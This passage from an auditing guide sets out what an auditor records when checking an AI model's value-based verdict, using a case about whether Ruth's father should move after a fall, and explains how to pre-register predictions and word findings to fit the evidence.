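| Values, their definitions and the date the auditor fixed them | safety means protection from physical harm, including a slow rescue after a fall |
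| Arguments, value labels and attacks, with doubtful labels marked | N1 (independence) attacks M1 (safety) |
| Rulings on disputed facts, and the evidence for them | he was not wearing his alarm pendant when he fell; the fees are unknown |
| Value ordering and who supplied it | safety, independence, savings, as stated by the model |
| Verdict, decisive preferences and overridden arguments | move; safety over independence, and safety over savings if the fees would use up his savings; N1 and possibly N2 |
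| Orderings that fit the model's other verdicts, with any cycles or exceptions | the cases that put safety above independence, and those that don't |
| Changes tested, the prediction for each and the results | independence first, predicted answer "stay", and how many of the 80 answers agreed |
| Rewards or penalties that depended on reasoning or justifications | the developer's account of what it trained and what it left alone |

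The entry for the value ordering needs particular care because three sources might give different rankings. Ruth's father may put independence first, the model's explanation may list safety first, and the auditor may infer from other cases that the model's answers usually favour savings. Recording only one ranking would hide the most important disagreement.

The auditor should write down the predictions before running the experiments. Otherwise it is too easy to explain a surprising answer afterwards by splitting a value or relabelling an argument. The auditor can correct a wrong label, but should keep the old version and test the new one on fresh cases.

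Auditors should word their findings to match the evidence. "Given these arguments, safety over independence decides the verdict" requires only the graph and the ordering. "The model's verdicts fit a ranking with safety first" requires a set of cases. "Safety influenced this answer" requires an experiment in which changing the risk to Ruth's father changed what the model recommended. Even that experiment shows only that the risk made a difference, and something nobody thought to vary may also have influenced the model.
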